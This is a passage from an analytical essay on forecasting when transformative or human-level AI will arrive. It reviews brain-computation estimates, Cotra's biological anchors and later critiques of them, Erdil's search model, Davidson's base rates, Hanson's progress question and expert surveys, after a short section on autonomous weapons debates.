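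High accuracy on a test of images would not be enough to keep a robot from targeting many civilians. Suppose that one person in a hundred in some area is a combatant, and that a robot correctly identifies 99 percent of combatants and 99 percent of civilians. Among 10,000 people, it would target 99 of the 100 combatants and 99 of the 9,900 civilians, so half of its targets would be civilians. To reduce that share to one in a hundred, it could misidentify only about one civilian in 10,000. These numbers are invented, and the same arithmetic applies to soldiers.

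Some of Sharkey's three points about distinction have held up better than others. Deep learning transformed image recognition soon after he wrote, and engineers can train a network to recognise civilians without writing a definition of one, just as they can with cats. Judging what people intend is harder, and training data for it are scarce. Sharkey accepted that machines might manage limited discrimination in narrow circumstances within fifty years, but he suspected that human-level judgement might never be feasible. Arkin, too, had narrow missions in mind, such as countering snipers. In 2013 he supported a moratorium until robots could meet the standard, whereas Sharkey wanted an international ban. They disagreed less about the robots of their day than about whether governments should leave the question open while engineers work on it.

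Proportionality is the rule that expected harm to civilians must not be excessive compared with the military advantage. Following it depends only partly on technology. Better sensors could help a robot estimate how many people a strike would kill. But Sharkey pointed out that there is no agreed measure for weighing those deaths against a military gain, and commanders have to use their judgement.

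Some of Sharkey's other objections would remain even if robots could see and reason perfectly. A court cannot meaningfully punish a machine, and responsibility for an unlawful killing could be spread among the commander, the programmer and the manufacturer. Legislators rather than engineers would have to assign that responsibility. He also feared that governments would go to war more readily if they could send robots instead of soldiers, an objection that becomes stronger as robots improve.

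## Forecasts built on the brain and on computing power

A forecaster who can't say how engineers will give robots better hands, or LLMs a better memory, can try to make a forecast that doesn't depend on the design. The human brain shows that some physical system can do the mental work people do. If forecasters can estimate how much computation the brain uses, and how quickly computation is getting cheaper, they can project when a company will be able to afford as much. In practice, they still have to make an assumption about design, namely how efficiently future programs will use computation, even though objections to today's systems seem irrelevant to a forecast that specifies no system.

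### How much the brain computes

In the late 1990s, Moravec made an estimate from the retina, because researchers understood it better than the rest of the nervous system. He reckoned that it detects edges and movement at about a million points, ten times a second, and that a robot's vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection. The brain is roughly 100,000 times as large as the retina, so he multiplied:

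10<sup>6</sup> × 10 × 100 × 10<sup>5</sup> = 10<sup>14</sup> instructions per second

He expected cheap computers to reach this speed in the 2020s. A decade earlier, in *Mind Children*, he had put the figure at 10<sup>13</sup> and expected a supercomputer to reach it by 2010 and a personal computer by 2030.

Kurzweil instead based his 1999 estimate of the brain's computing power on its connections. He assumed 100 billion neurons with 1,000 connections each, and 200 calculations a second at every connection, for a total of 2 × 10<sup>16</sup> calculations a second. He expected a $1,000 computer to match this by about 2020. Erdil recounts that Kurzweil combined his estimate of the brain with Moore's law to predict human-level AI in 2029.

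Joe Carlsmith reviewed the question for Open Philanthropy in 2020. The brain has between 10<sup>14</sup> and 10<sup>15</sup> synapses, and each passes on a signal between 0.1 and 2 times a second. If a computer needs between 1 and 100 FLOP to reproduce the effect of one signal, the total is between 10<sup>13</sup> and 2 × 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP per second. Many later forecasters have used 10<sup>15</sup>.

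These disagreements change the forecast date by a modest number of years, even when the estimates differ by a large factor, because the trends are exponential. Kurzweil's figure is 200 times Moravec's, but if the price of computation halves every eighteen months, that difference moves the date by less than twelve years.

A bigger problem is that we can use the speed of the brain to estimate how much computation it takes to run a mind, but not how much it takes to produce one. A single high-end AI chip can now perform about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, so Moravec was roughly right about hardware. But the chip does nothing intelligent until somebody trains a network to run on it, and training a large network takes vastly more computation than running it for a second.

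### Cotra's biological anchors

In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020) tried to estimate how much computation it would take to train transformative AI (TAI) with the methods of 2020, and when a company could afford that much. Cotra used the term to mean a model whose copies would together change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did, as Epoch AI explains in a guide to the report. This definition is about the model's effects, so transformative AI isn't the same as human-level AI.

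Her main estimates use this formula:

training FLOP = *F* × *H* × *D*

*F* is the computation the model uses per "subjective second", the time it takes to process as much as a person does in one second. A language model processes three or four words in a subjective second. Cotra estimated the brain's computation at 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second and set *F* at ten times that, assuming that engineers' designs would be less efficient than evolution's.

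*D* is the number of data points the model needs, and it grows with the number of adjustable parameters. She assumed the model would have the same ratio of computation to parameters as existing networks, which gives about 3 × 10<sup>14</sup> parameters, close to the number of synapses in the brain.

*H* is the effective horizon length, or how much experience it takes to tell whether a change to the model has made it better or worse. A model that predicts the next word finds out almost at once. A model that learns to run a company might have to wait years. Cotra called this her biggest source of uncertainty, and considered everything from one second to several years plausible. With a horizon of about nine hours, or 3.2 × 10<sup>4</sup> seconds, and 10<sup>14</sup> data points, the formula gives:

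10<sup>16</sup> × 3.2 × 10<sup>4</sup> × 10<sup>14</sup> ≈ 3 × 10<sup>34</sup> FLOP

For comparison, training DeepMind's StarCraft player AlphaStar, one of the largest training runs before Cotra's report, took about 10<sup>23</sup> floating-point operations. Cotra made three estimates of this type, with short, medium and long horizons, and three others that use biology differently. She called all six anchors and gave each a weight.

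| Anchor | What it takes from biology | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Computation in one brain from birth to age 32 | 10<sup>28</sup> | 5% |
| Short horizon | Brain's speed, horizon of seconds to minutes | 10<sup>31</sup> | 20% |
| Genome | Brain's speed, as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 3 × 10<sup>33</sup> | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Brain's speed, horizon of minutes to days | 3 × 10<sup>34</sup> | 30% |
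| Long horizon | Brain's speed, horizon of hours to decades | 10<sup>38</sup> | 15% |
| Evolution | Computation in all nervous systems since the first neurons | 10<sup>41</sup> | 10% |
| None of these is enough | | | 10% |

The lifetime anchor starts from 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, which is 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second for a billion seconds. Cotra multiplied this by about a thousand, partly because GPT-3 had needed around a hundred human lifetimes of reading. She then raised it again because companies had trained models near the low end of the range without transformative effects. For the evolution anchor, she assumed that about 10<sup>21</sup> ancestral animals were alive at any time, each with roughly the computing power of a nematode, a tiny worm.

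The weights are her judgement, and she expected readers to disagree with them. Added in order, they total 35 percent before the medium-horizon anchor and 65 percent with it included, so the median of her combined distribution is close to 3 × 10<sup>34</sup> FLOP.

To turn computation into dates, Cotra projected three trends, which Epoch AI sets out. Better algorithms would halve the computation needed for a given result every two to three years. The price of computation would halve every 2.5 years, until it had fallen by a factor of a million. Spending on the largest training run would rise quickly until 2025 and then double every two years, up to 1 percent of the GDP of the largest economy. The probability for a given year is then:

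P(affordable by year *y*) = Σ weight × P(anchor's requirement in year *y* ≤ computation affordable in year *y*)

The combined probability of transformative AI was about 8 percent by 2030, 47 percent by 2050 and 78 percent by 2100. The model's median was 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050. She assumed that transformative AI would not arrive this century if none of the anchors was enough, and this accounts for 10 of the 22 percentage points by which the 2100 figure falls short of 100 percent.

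She also published conservative and aggressive versions, which *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* compares with her best guess. The chance of transformative AI by 2036 was 2 percent in the conservative version, 18 percent in her best guess and 45 percent in the aggressive version. The range for 2100 was narrower, from 60 to 90 percent. The method therefore gave much better evidence that transformative AI will probably arrive this century than about whether it will arrive in the 2030s or the 2080s.

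Cotra revised her forecast in August 2022, in *Two year update on my personal AI timelines*. She moved her median to about 2040 and put the probability at 15 percent by 2030, 35 percent by 2036 and 60 percent by 2050. More recently, she has said that self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years, which suggests an even earlier date, although it is a different event.

### Where technical objections enter

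Technical objections still apply to Cotra's method, but their effect on the forecast can be estimated. Someone who thinks neural networks learn too inefficiently can raise the computation required. On her long-run trends, cheaper chips, better algorithms and higher spending together multiply effective computing power by about 2.5 each year, so a tenfold increase in the requirement delays the forecast by about 2.6 years. An objection would have to raise the requirement by many factors of ten to delay the forecast by decades.

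Patel's complaint that LLMs can't learn on the job affects the forecast through *H*. If a model can pick up that ability only by practising whole jobs, the long-horizon anchor applies. If it can build the ability from shorter pieces, as a model learns to write essays by predicting one word at a time, the short-horizon anchor may be enough. The medians of those anchors differ by a factor of ten million, or eighteen years at the same rate of growth. Cotra noticed in 2020 that models were poor at learning new skills quickly, but thought they might be too small. By her estimates, the models of the time should have been only somewhat more capable than bees.

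Other objections can't be expressed as a number. Karnofsky's *Forecasting transformative AI* discusses the claim that AI only recognises patterns and will never truly understand anything without a fundamentally new approach. In Cotra's model, that claim belongs in the last row of the table, the 10 percent chance that no anchor is enough. Karnofsky accepts that it could be right, but points out that it would rule out transformative AI within several decades only if researchers couldn't make the necessary breakthroughs in that time, even with far more money and talent than they have had before. He also thinks that critics who make the claim have a poor record of predicting which tasks will be hard for AI.

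He also gives a reason the method could predict AI too early. It treats computing power as the bottleneck, but a company also has to set up training so that a model gets a huge number of tries at the important tasks. That could be too difficult for science or management, however cheap chips become. The shortage of touch data is the same problem for robots.

Cotra also adjusted her forecast to account for the failures of existing systems. She treated the lack of transformative AI in 2020 as conclusive evidence against requirements below 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, partial evidence against those between 10<sup>23</sup> and 10<sup>27</sup>, and no evidence against those above 10<sup>27</sup>. This removed about 30 percent of the lifetime anchor's probability and 10 percent of the short-horizon anchor's, and barely changed the other anchors.

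A forecaster can apply the same rule today. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 probably took more than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP to train in early 2025. If algorithms had become three times as efficient every year since 2020, training an equivalent model with 2020 methods would have taken about 2 × 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP (10<sup>26</sup> × 3<sup>5</sup>), which is above the median of the lifetime anchor. GPT-4.5's faults are therefore good evidence against that anchor, but they provide little evidence about the other five, which carry 85 percent of the weight.

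### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, rejected the whole method in a 2021 dialogue. He argued that a future AI will not use computation the way the brain does, so the amount the brain uses is almost no guide to the amount an AI will need. He pointed out that the brain runs on about 20 watts, yet nobody would predict that AI will arrive when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. He cited Moravec as someone who had already reasoned this way and predicted too early a date.

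He also expected researchers to find new methods that nobody could represent as a steady improvement in efficiency. No amount of money would have bought a working aeroplane in 1900, so there was no cost of flight to extrapolate. By 1920, factories were making aeroplanes.

Karnofsky answered in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that most of the criticism targeted assumptions Cotra had not made. She estimated when companies could afford to build transformative AI by training one giant model with the methods of 2020 if they found nothing better, but she did not claim that they would build it that way. She thought researchers probably would find something better, so she expected her model to underestimate progress in later decades. On his blog, Cold Takes, Karnofsky described the method as a way to bound the date rather than pinpoint it.

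That is a reasonable defence of the later part of the forecast, but if better methods are likely, 2050 is closer to a latest date than to the median people took it for. Yudkowsky himself argued that transformative AI would arrive sooner than Cotra thought, because either existing methods would work quickly or people would be looking hard for new ones in the meantime. In *Biological Anchors*, a 2022 review on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander found Yudkowsky's doubts about the anchors and about predictable progress more persuasive, but thought they mostly added uncertainty in both directions.

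The 20-watt comparison is also a weaker objection than it looks, because electrical power was never scarce for computers, whereas a shortage of computation held neural networks back for decades. The comparison does show that how much of something the brain uses isn't a useful guide without separate evidence that more of it makes machines more capable. For computation, that evidence comes from neural networks, so Cotra's forecast depends on them more than a summary of its method suggests.

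### Which number was wrong

Alexander returned to the report in 2026, in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* on Astral Codex Ten. He thought Cotra had been right that more computation would drive progress, and close on both the price of computation and companies' willingness to pay for it, but badly wrong about algorithms. She expected their efficiency to improve by about 30 percent a year, but it improved by about 200 percent a year, roughly tripling annually.

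Forecasters combine the two kinds of progress in one measure, effective compute. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines it as the computation used in training multiplied by the gain in efficiency. Alexander relies on John Crox's comparison of Epoch AI's measurements with the assumptions of Cotra and Tom Davidson, who extended her model in 2023. Cotra and Davidson had expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year. It grew 10.7-fold, because each year companies used 3.6 times as much computation and used it three times as efficiently.

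In a simplified version of Cotra's model, the forecast depends on how fast effective compute grows. Training GPT-3 took about 3 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP in 2020, and the middle of her distribution for the compute needed to train transformative AI is around 3 × 10<sup>34</sup>, so effective compute has to grow by a factor of 10<sup>11</sup>. At a constant yearly growth factor *g*, that takes 11 / log<sub>10</sub>(*g*) years.

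| Assumption | Yearly growth | Years needed | Date reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's trends for the years after 2025 | 2.5 | 28 | 2048 |
| Growth Alexander says she and Davidson expected | 3.6 | 20 | 2040 |
| The same, with algorithms corrected | 8.3 | 12 | 2032 |
| Epoch AI's measurements | 10.7 | 11 | 2031 |

This calculation leaves out the limits on each trend and the spread of the anchors, but it comes close to Cotra's median in the first row. Correcting the growth in efficiency makes the date in the second row eight years earlier, and correcting everything else makes it only one year earlier still. The gap between the first two rows suggests another error, which Alexander does not stress. Cotra expected spending growth to slow after 2025, and letting the fast growth of the early 2020s continue gives an earlier date even with her figure for algorithms.

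Cotra had warned readers that she spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other part of the model. Her main source was a 2020 study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of the computation needed to match AlexNet, the network that won the 2012 image-recognition contest. By 2019 the computation needed had fallen 44-fold, halving about every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress than that, because researchers can work directly on a narrow test but not on a transformative model that does not exist yet. Alexander's explanation for the error is that matching AlexNet had become easy, and later research found much faster progress on hard tasks than on easy ones.

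Davidson's model shows the same sensitivity. Adding AI's help with AI research moved the median from 2053 to 2043. Alexander reports that with Epoch AI's numbers, Crox's version gives 2030. The measured trends alone moved Crox's date for full automation of the economy only from about 2040 to late 2034. He got the rest of the change by assuming that the AI systems of 2024 could already automate about 2.5 percent of AI research tasks. The method was meant to avoid relying on such judgements about present abilities.

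Transformative AI by Cotra's definition has not arrived, so nobody can yet say that the 2050 forecast was wrong. Alexander compares an old forecast with newer ones, which may also be mistaken. The error in forecasting the growth of effective compute is better established, because Epoch AI measured that growth.

According to Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Nostalgebraist had come closest to finding the fault beforehand. He complained that the model, though complicated, depended on one or two numbers, mainly the continuation of Moore's law, and added almost as an aside that its forecast of algorithmic progress relied on a single paper. Marius Hobbhahn, of the safety organisation Apollo Research, thought the model was overconfident because it used fixed values for such numbers instead of ranges. In her best guess, Cotra gave less than a 10 percent chance to dates as early as the one Alexander,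 in 2026, considers the current median forecast.

### What the retrospective leaves in dispute

Alexander thinks the strange anchors did little harm. The lifetime and evolution anchors roughly cancel out, and the model gives almost the same median with the medium-horizon anchor alone. The weights support his view, since the middle of the distribution falls within that anchor.

*Contra Alexander's half defence of bio anchors*, a 2026 reply on the forum LessWrong, argues that this is a poor defence. An economist who gave a 10 percent chance to the return of Christ and another 10 percent to help from aliens might still have a sensible median forecast for economic growth, but nobody would trust the rest of the analysis. The reply adds that multiplying rough guesses can work because their errors partly cancel. If five guesses are each typically wrong by a factor of two, their product is typically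 wrong by a factor of about 2<sup>√5</sup>, or 4.7. This fails if the guesser doesn't understand one of the inputs at all. Cotra's anchors range from 10<sup>28</sup> to 10<sup>41</sup>, so they are rival accounts of what training is rather than noisy measurements of one quantity.

The reply also disputes Alexander's view on whether Yudkowsky's change of method has happened. Alexander sees two breaks in the trends: a jump in the growth of training runs around 2010, and faster growth in time horizons from 2024, when reasoning models appeared. He doesn't count the second as the kind of breakthrough Yudkowsky meant, but the reply does, citing estimates that GPT-5 took only about 2.5 times as much computation to train as GPT-4, while each earlier generation took about a hundred times as much as the one before. A commenter answers that long reasoning soon costs more than hiring people, so it can't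 replace growth in training for long. Reasoning models only extend the existing design, but Cotra's measure did miss them, because it counts only the computation used in training.

Alexander may have misjudged one anchor. He argued early in 2026 that the anchor with a horizon of seconds had been ruled out, because AI could already do tasks that take people hours and had not transformed the world. But he was using METR's time horizon, which is how long a task takes a person. Cotra's horizon length is how long a model must run in training before its performance can be judged. LLMs get most of their training from predicting the next word, which has about the shortest horizon possible. Yet Faisal reported that by late 2026 the best of them could finish tasks that take people about a work week. That suggests that short-horizon training carries over to long tasks better than Cotra feared, which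 makes her anchors that require less computing power more plausible.

David Schneider-Joseph raised a different problem, which Alexander passed on in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422*. Cotra had estimated how much worse human designs are than natural ones partly by comparing dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. She would have got about the same answer in 2000 or 2040. But algorithms were far less efficient in 2000 than in 2020, so such comparisons can't show how good a particular year's algorithms are. Because the estimate leaves out the design, it applies to any machine and contains almost no information about when a good one will exist.

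One commenter on the retrospective suspected that what sounded reasonable at the time had determined Cotra's answer, and that she would have adjusted some other number if she had got algorithmic progress right. Alexander replied that she had little room to choose, because the study she used was the only suitable one available. The commenter pointed to her 2022 update, where she shortened her timelines for several reasons other than faster algorithms. Outsiders can't settle this, but the exchange shows that judgement can enter a model of this kind at many points.

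Cotra projected algorithmic progress and spending separately. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, assume instead that companies find better algorithms partly by spending more on computation. If so, a slowdown in spending would also slow algorithmic progress, and a forecaster who lowered only one of these projections would expect AI too soon. They also assume that software cannot improve at a runaway pace without more chips.

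### Erdil's search for an algorithm

Erdil uses the brain in a simpler way. He lists four things that together would be enough to build a network that can do any mental task a person can:

- about 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second to run it
- about 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP to train it, the computation in a brain over thirty years
- as much training data as a person takes in while growing up
- a learning algorithm as good as the brain's

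Erdil reckons that developers have had the first three for most tasks since about 2023, so they must still lack the algorithm. He gives two upper limits on how hard it could be to find. The algorithm should be much smaller than 100 megabytes, because the genome has to contain it. Finding it should take far less than 10<sup>45</sup> FLOP, because thermodynamics limits how much useful computation evolution could have done.

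He then treats research as a search. AI developers have so far used somewhere between 10<sup>26</sup> and 10<sup>30</sup> FLOP in total, and the search will succeed at some unknown point between there and 10<sup>45</sup>. Erdil spreads the probability evenly across orders of magnitude, so success between 10<sup>30</sup> and 10<sup>31</sup> is as likely as success between 10<sup>44</sup> and 10<sup>45</sup>. If total computation grows from *S* to *G* × *S*, and the upper bound is *U*, the chance of success is:

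P = log<sub>10</sub>(*G*) / (log<sub>10</sub>(*U*) − log<sub>10</sub>(*S*))

He expects a thousandfold increase by the end of the decade. From 10<sup>30</sup>, that covers 3 of the 15 remaining orders of magnitude, or 20 percent. He halves this to allow for errors in the model, which leaves a 10 percent chance of human-level AI by 2030.

The table shows the result before halving, for different starting points and upper bounds.

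| Computation used so far | Bound 10<sup>35</sup> | Bound 10<sup>41</sup> | Bound 10<sup>45</sup> | Bound 10<sup>50</sup> |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>26</sup> | 33% | 20% | 16% | 13% |
| 10<sup>28</sup> | 43% | 23% | 18% | 14% |
| 10<sup>30</sup> | 60% | 27% | 20% | 15% |

Erdil's 20 percent uses the top of his range for the starting point, but using the bottom would lower it only to 16 percent. Replacing his bound with Cotra's estimate for evolution, 10<sup>41</sup>, raises it to 27 percent. The bound could also be too low, because evolution may have been lucky. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom argued in 2012 that people would find themselves on a planet where intelligence had evolved, however rarely that happens. If it took 100,000 planets like Earth to produce intelligence once, the bound would be 10<sup>50</sup> and the forecast 15 percent. Only a much lower bound would change the result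 drastically, and a forecaster would need a specific reason to think the algorithm was that easy to find.

Erdil's choice to spread the probability evenly across orders of magnitude matters far more than either end of the range. If he had spread it evenly across FLOP instead, the chance of success by 10<sup>33</sup> would be about one in a trillion (10<sup>33</sup>/10<sup>45</sup>), because nine tenths of the range lies between 10<sup>44</sup> and 10<sup>45</sup>. His choice is the usual one when nobody knows a quantity's scale, but it isn't based on evidence about algorithms.

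In Erdil's formula, each failure raises the chance that the next thousandfold increase in computing will succeed. If the search reaches 10<sup>33</sup> FLOP without success, the next such increase covers 3 of the remaining 12 orders of magnitude, so the chance rises to 25 percent. A critic like Brooks would say that repeated failure shows the problem is harder than people thought, and the only way to reflect that in the formula is to raise the upper bound. A thousandfold increase every five years would cover all fifteen orders by 2050, but growth may slow, because companies can't keep multiplying their spending at that pace for 25 years.

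It is also unclear how much of companies' computation counts as searching. They use most of it to train and run variants of one design, and even a trillion chatbot conversations don't test a new learning algorithm. If only a hundredth of the total went to searching, and that share stayed constant, the starting point would fall by two orders of magnitude, but the answer would hardly change. If companies search only among transformers, however, they may never try the algorithm they need. Erdil notes that they don't have to match the brain's algorithm, because they can make up for a worse one with more training and spread the cost over millions of copies. He expects the first human-level systems to work this way and therefore considers 10 percent too low. Objections to LLMs hardly affect the calculation, because they confirm that the algorithm is missing, which Erdil already assumes, and don't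 show how far away it is.

### Would the trend have held anyway?

All these forecasts extend a trend, but a long run of data doesn't show why a trend should continue. Armstrong and colleagues propose testing unexplained trends by imagining that history had gone slightly differently and asking whether the pattern would still have appeared. If small accidents could have prevented it, the pattern is a weak basis for prediction, or it depends on an unstated assumption.

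They apply it to a model by the economist Robin Hanson, who treated the growth of the human brain, hunting, farming and industry as a series of revolutions and used their timing to predict another, probably caused by AI. Those revolutions could easily have come at different times. A harsher climate might have confined people to a few regions and delayed farming. The ancient Greeks might have begun a slower industrial revolution, or Europe might have lacked coal. Dates that depend on such accidents are not much help in predicting the next revolution.

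Moore's law does much better on this test. Armstrong and colleagues find it hard to imagine a world that kept its technological civilisation but whose chips did not improve exponentially. Computing has kept improving through changes in the underlying technology, so removing any one invention would probably not have stopped the improvement. They suggest that the law might require a free market. If so, the test has revealed an unstated assumption.

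Kurzweil's forecasts for computing pass for the same reason, though his wider "law of accelerating returns" does not. The law is supposed to explain the pace of biological evolution and of all technology, including computing. But a meteor or a nearby gamma-ray burst could have delayed complex life by millions of years, and a second, deadlier Black Death could have ruined Europe before the Renaissance. Small, isolated populations have even lost technologies, as happened in Tasmania. Armstrong and colleagues found no evolutionary biologist or cosmologist who endorsed the law, and concluded that it is almost certainly wrong as a scientific theory. Kurzweil's date of 2029 depends only on the narrower trend in computing, so the wider law's failure does not undermine it.

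The test depends on the imagination of whoever applies it, and it can't show when a trend will end. Moore's law would have appeared in most versions of the twentieth century, but it still has physical limits. The test is more useful for comparing the trends in a forecast like Cotra's. The falling price of computation passes about as well as Moore's law, since many companies and industries want cheaper chips. Spending on the largest training runs does less well because it depends on the decisions of a handful of companies and their investors. If OpenAI had given up on large language models after GPT-2, the rise in spending might have started years later. Algorithmic efficiency falls in between, because many groups work on it but a few ideas, such as the transformer, may account for much of the gain.

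## Forecasts built on base rates, expert surveys and properties any design would share

Forecasts based on computing power still need an estimate of how efficiently future programs will use it. Other forecasters try to avoid that estimate by looking at how long ambitious research projects usually take, asking many experts for a date, or looking for laws that apply to any machine. Technical objections hardly affect a base rate, and each survey respondent decides privately how much weight to give them.

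### A base rate for AGI

In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Davidson (2021) asks what chance of AGI by 2036 someone could reasonably give if they had been isolated since 1956, when AI research began. This person has since learned only how much effort went into the field each year and that nobody has built AGI. Davidson defines AGI as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more money.

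He treats every year of research as a trial with the same unknown chance of success. For such cases, the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed starting with one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, then adding the real observations. By 2020 there had been 64 years of failure, which makes one success in 66 observations and gives about a 20 percent chance of AGI in the next sixteen years. But the same rule implies that the researchers of 1956 had a 50 percent chance of succeeding in their first year and a 91 percent chance within ten, although hardly any ambitious project goes that well.

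Davidson keeps the arithmetic but starts with many more imaginary failures. If the chance of success in the first year is 1/*N*, it is as if one try in *N* had succeeded before the work began. After *n* real failures, there is one success in *N* + *n* observations, so:

P(success next year) = 1 / (*N* + *n*)

His general formula replaces *n* with *n*/*v*, where *v* is the number of imaginary successes. A larger *v* makes the forecaster lose confidence more slowly, but his main case uses *v* = 1.

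With *N* = 300 and *n* = 64, the chance of success next year is 1/364, so the chance of failure is 363/364. If that year fails, the chance of failure in the following year is 364/365, and so on. Over sixteen years, each denominator cancels the next numerator:

363/364 × 364/365 × … × 378/379 = 363/379

The chance of success by 2036 is therefore 1 − 363/379, or about 4 percent. The fraction 363/379 has the same form as the rule *T*/(*T* + *t*) for the Riemann hypothesis, except that AI research counts as 363 years old instead of 64.

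The 1/300 figure comes from comparisons with other projects. Davidson lists eleven major scientific and technological efforts that took a median of 75 years to complete, and he also considers how rarely a technology transforms work and society. He calls all these arguments fairly weak and prefers a range from 1/1,000 to 1/100. He also tried measuring trials by growth in researchers' total work, or in the computation used for AI, instead of by years. Both were growing quickly, so these methods put many more trials before 2036.

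| What counts as a trial | Low first-trial chance | Central | High | High, with research starting in 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| Growth in researchers' work | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| Growth in computation | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

Davidson then gave each version a weight and left some probability for AGI being impossible. His overall estimate of the chance of AGI was 8 percent by 2036, with a plausible range of 1 to 18 percent, and 20 percent by 2100, with a range of 5 to 35 percent. A year earlier, Cotra had given transformative AI a 78 percent chance by 2100. The two forecasts are about different events and also rest on different evidence. Cotra's includes an estimate of how much computation is enough, which Davidson's lacks.

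### Leaving out visible progress

The only new evidence this method counts is another year without success. Technical objections such as Brooks's argument about touch don't otherwise change the forecast, and neither do research results such as the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Six more years of failure, from 2020 to 2026, reduce the yearly chance from 1/364 to 1/370. The chance of AGI by 2036 falls further, from 4.2 to 2.6 percent (10/379), mainly because fewer years remain.

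Davidson counts this as both a strength and a weakness. The forecaster doesn't have to judge how far researchers have come toward AGI, which people have often judged badly. But the method therefore ignores how close current AI systems are to AGI, which many consider the most important evidence. In 2021, Davidson thought this made his near-term figures too high, because the best systems were so far from AGI, but by 2026 it probably made them too low.

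Davidson meant the result as a starting point for forecasters to adjust with other evidence. One way is to multiply the odds by how much more likely the evidence would be if AGI were close than if it weren't. Suppose that systems as capable as those of 2026 are ten times as likely to exist if AGI arrives by 2036 as if it doesn't. The odds then rise from 10:369 to 100:369, and the probability from 2.6 to 21 percent. The factor of ten is invented, and a forecaster has to estimate the real one using the kind of judgement Davidson was trying to avoid.

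A forecaster can treat an objection the same way, by asking how much less likely critics would be to raise it if AGI were close. Critics have found real faults in every generation of AI since at least 1965, so a sound objection is weak evidence about when AGI will arrive. An objection that has outlasted several designs, such as the one about robot hands, is stronger evidence, at least for forecasts that include manual work. A forecaster can therefore sensibly leave visible progress out of a first estimate, but would find it hard to justify leaving it out of the final one.

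A commenter on *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a LessWrong post explaining the method, called it useless because research has no clear "first trial" that anyone could assign a chance to. Davidson accepts that the trials are unrealistic. He compared his model with others in which researchers must complete several steps in order. The yearly chance of success in those models was much lower at first, but after a few decades it was within a factor of two of his. The choice of 1/300 matters much more than the assumption of yearly trials.

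### Hanson's question

Starting in 2012, Robin Hanson asked people with about twenty years in a subfield of AI what share of the distance to human-level ability their subfield had covered in that time. He collected their answers in *AI Progress Estimate*. He asked them to think of the subfield as people had conceived it twenty years before, since anyone looking back can pick out an area that happened to do well.

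Hanson's own guess, for work on probability, was 5 to 10 percent. If a field covers a fraction *f* of the distance in twenty years and keeps the same pace, the time left is:

20 × (1 − *f*) / *f*

This gives 380 years for 5 percent and 180 for 10 percent. Hanson concluded that human-level AI was probably "at least a century" away at current rates, and perhaps many centuries. The last column of the table below applies the formula to some of the answers he collected.

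| Year | Researcher | Subfield | Progress in 20 years | Years left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Melanie Mitchell | Reasoning by analogy | 5% | 380 |
| 2013 | Claire Cardie | Natural language processing | 20% | 80 |
| 2014 | Aaron Dollar | Robotic grasping | Under 1% | Over 1,980 |
| 2016 | Henry Kautz | Language | 10% | 180 |
| 2017 | Thore Husfeldt | Explanations people can understand | Under 0.5% | Over 3,980 |

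The predicted dates for language were far too late. Cardie's answer implies 2093 and Kautz's 2196, but LLMs could handle ambiguous everyday language by about 2020. The predicted order was more accurate, since language did advance well before grasping. The researchers seem to have known which problems were harder, but their estimates of how long each would take were poor.

One problem with this extrapolation is that it assumes a constant pace. If the pace doubles every decade, a field that has covered 5 percent of the distance in twenty years needs about 39 more years, compared with 380 at a constant pace. AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* applied the constant-pace extrapolation to Hanson's roughly fifteen answers and to a larger survey from 2016, counting from 2020. The median was 372 years for Hanson's group and 36 for the 2016 respondents. In the 2016 survey, answers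 from people with less than ten years in their field implied 24 years, and answers from the eight people with at least twenty years implied 142. Two thirds of the 2016 respondents thought progress was accelerating, which would explain the pattern, because newcomers had seen only the fast recent years. Newcomers may also have overrated the progress they had seen.

Hanson's question also works poorly when the design of AI changes. It treats AI as a set of subfields that progress separately, but LLMs took over much of the work of several subfields at once. A researcher in 2013 could have described the previous twenty years perfectly and still had no way to foresee this.

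### Large surveys and their wording

In most surveys, experts give a date. In October 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues, and reported the results in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They asked some when "high-level machine intelligence" would arrive, meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They asked others when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply. Both questions are about what is feasible, not what companies will adopt.

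The Forecasting Research Institute runs a regular panel of computer scientists, economists, industry staff, policy researchers and superforecasters. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the panel's answers from April and May 2026. To count as AGI in the survey, a system must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

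| Asked in | Respondents | Event | Even odds by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | AI researchers | Every task | 2060 |
| 2023 | AI researchers | Every task | 2047 |
| 2022 | AI researchers | Every occupation | 2164 |
| 2023 | AI researchers | Every occupation | 2116 |
| 2026 | Expert panel | AGI, if it arrives before 2100 | 2050 |
| 2026 | Superforecasters | AGI, if it arrives before 2100 | 2047 |

The 69-year gap between the forecasts for tasks and occupations is hard to justify, since an occupation consists of tasks. Grace and colleagues can't fully explain it. They point out that people in the occupations group first had to think about truck drivers, surgeons and other workers, and to name a job that would be among the last to be automated. That may have brought the hardest cases to mind.

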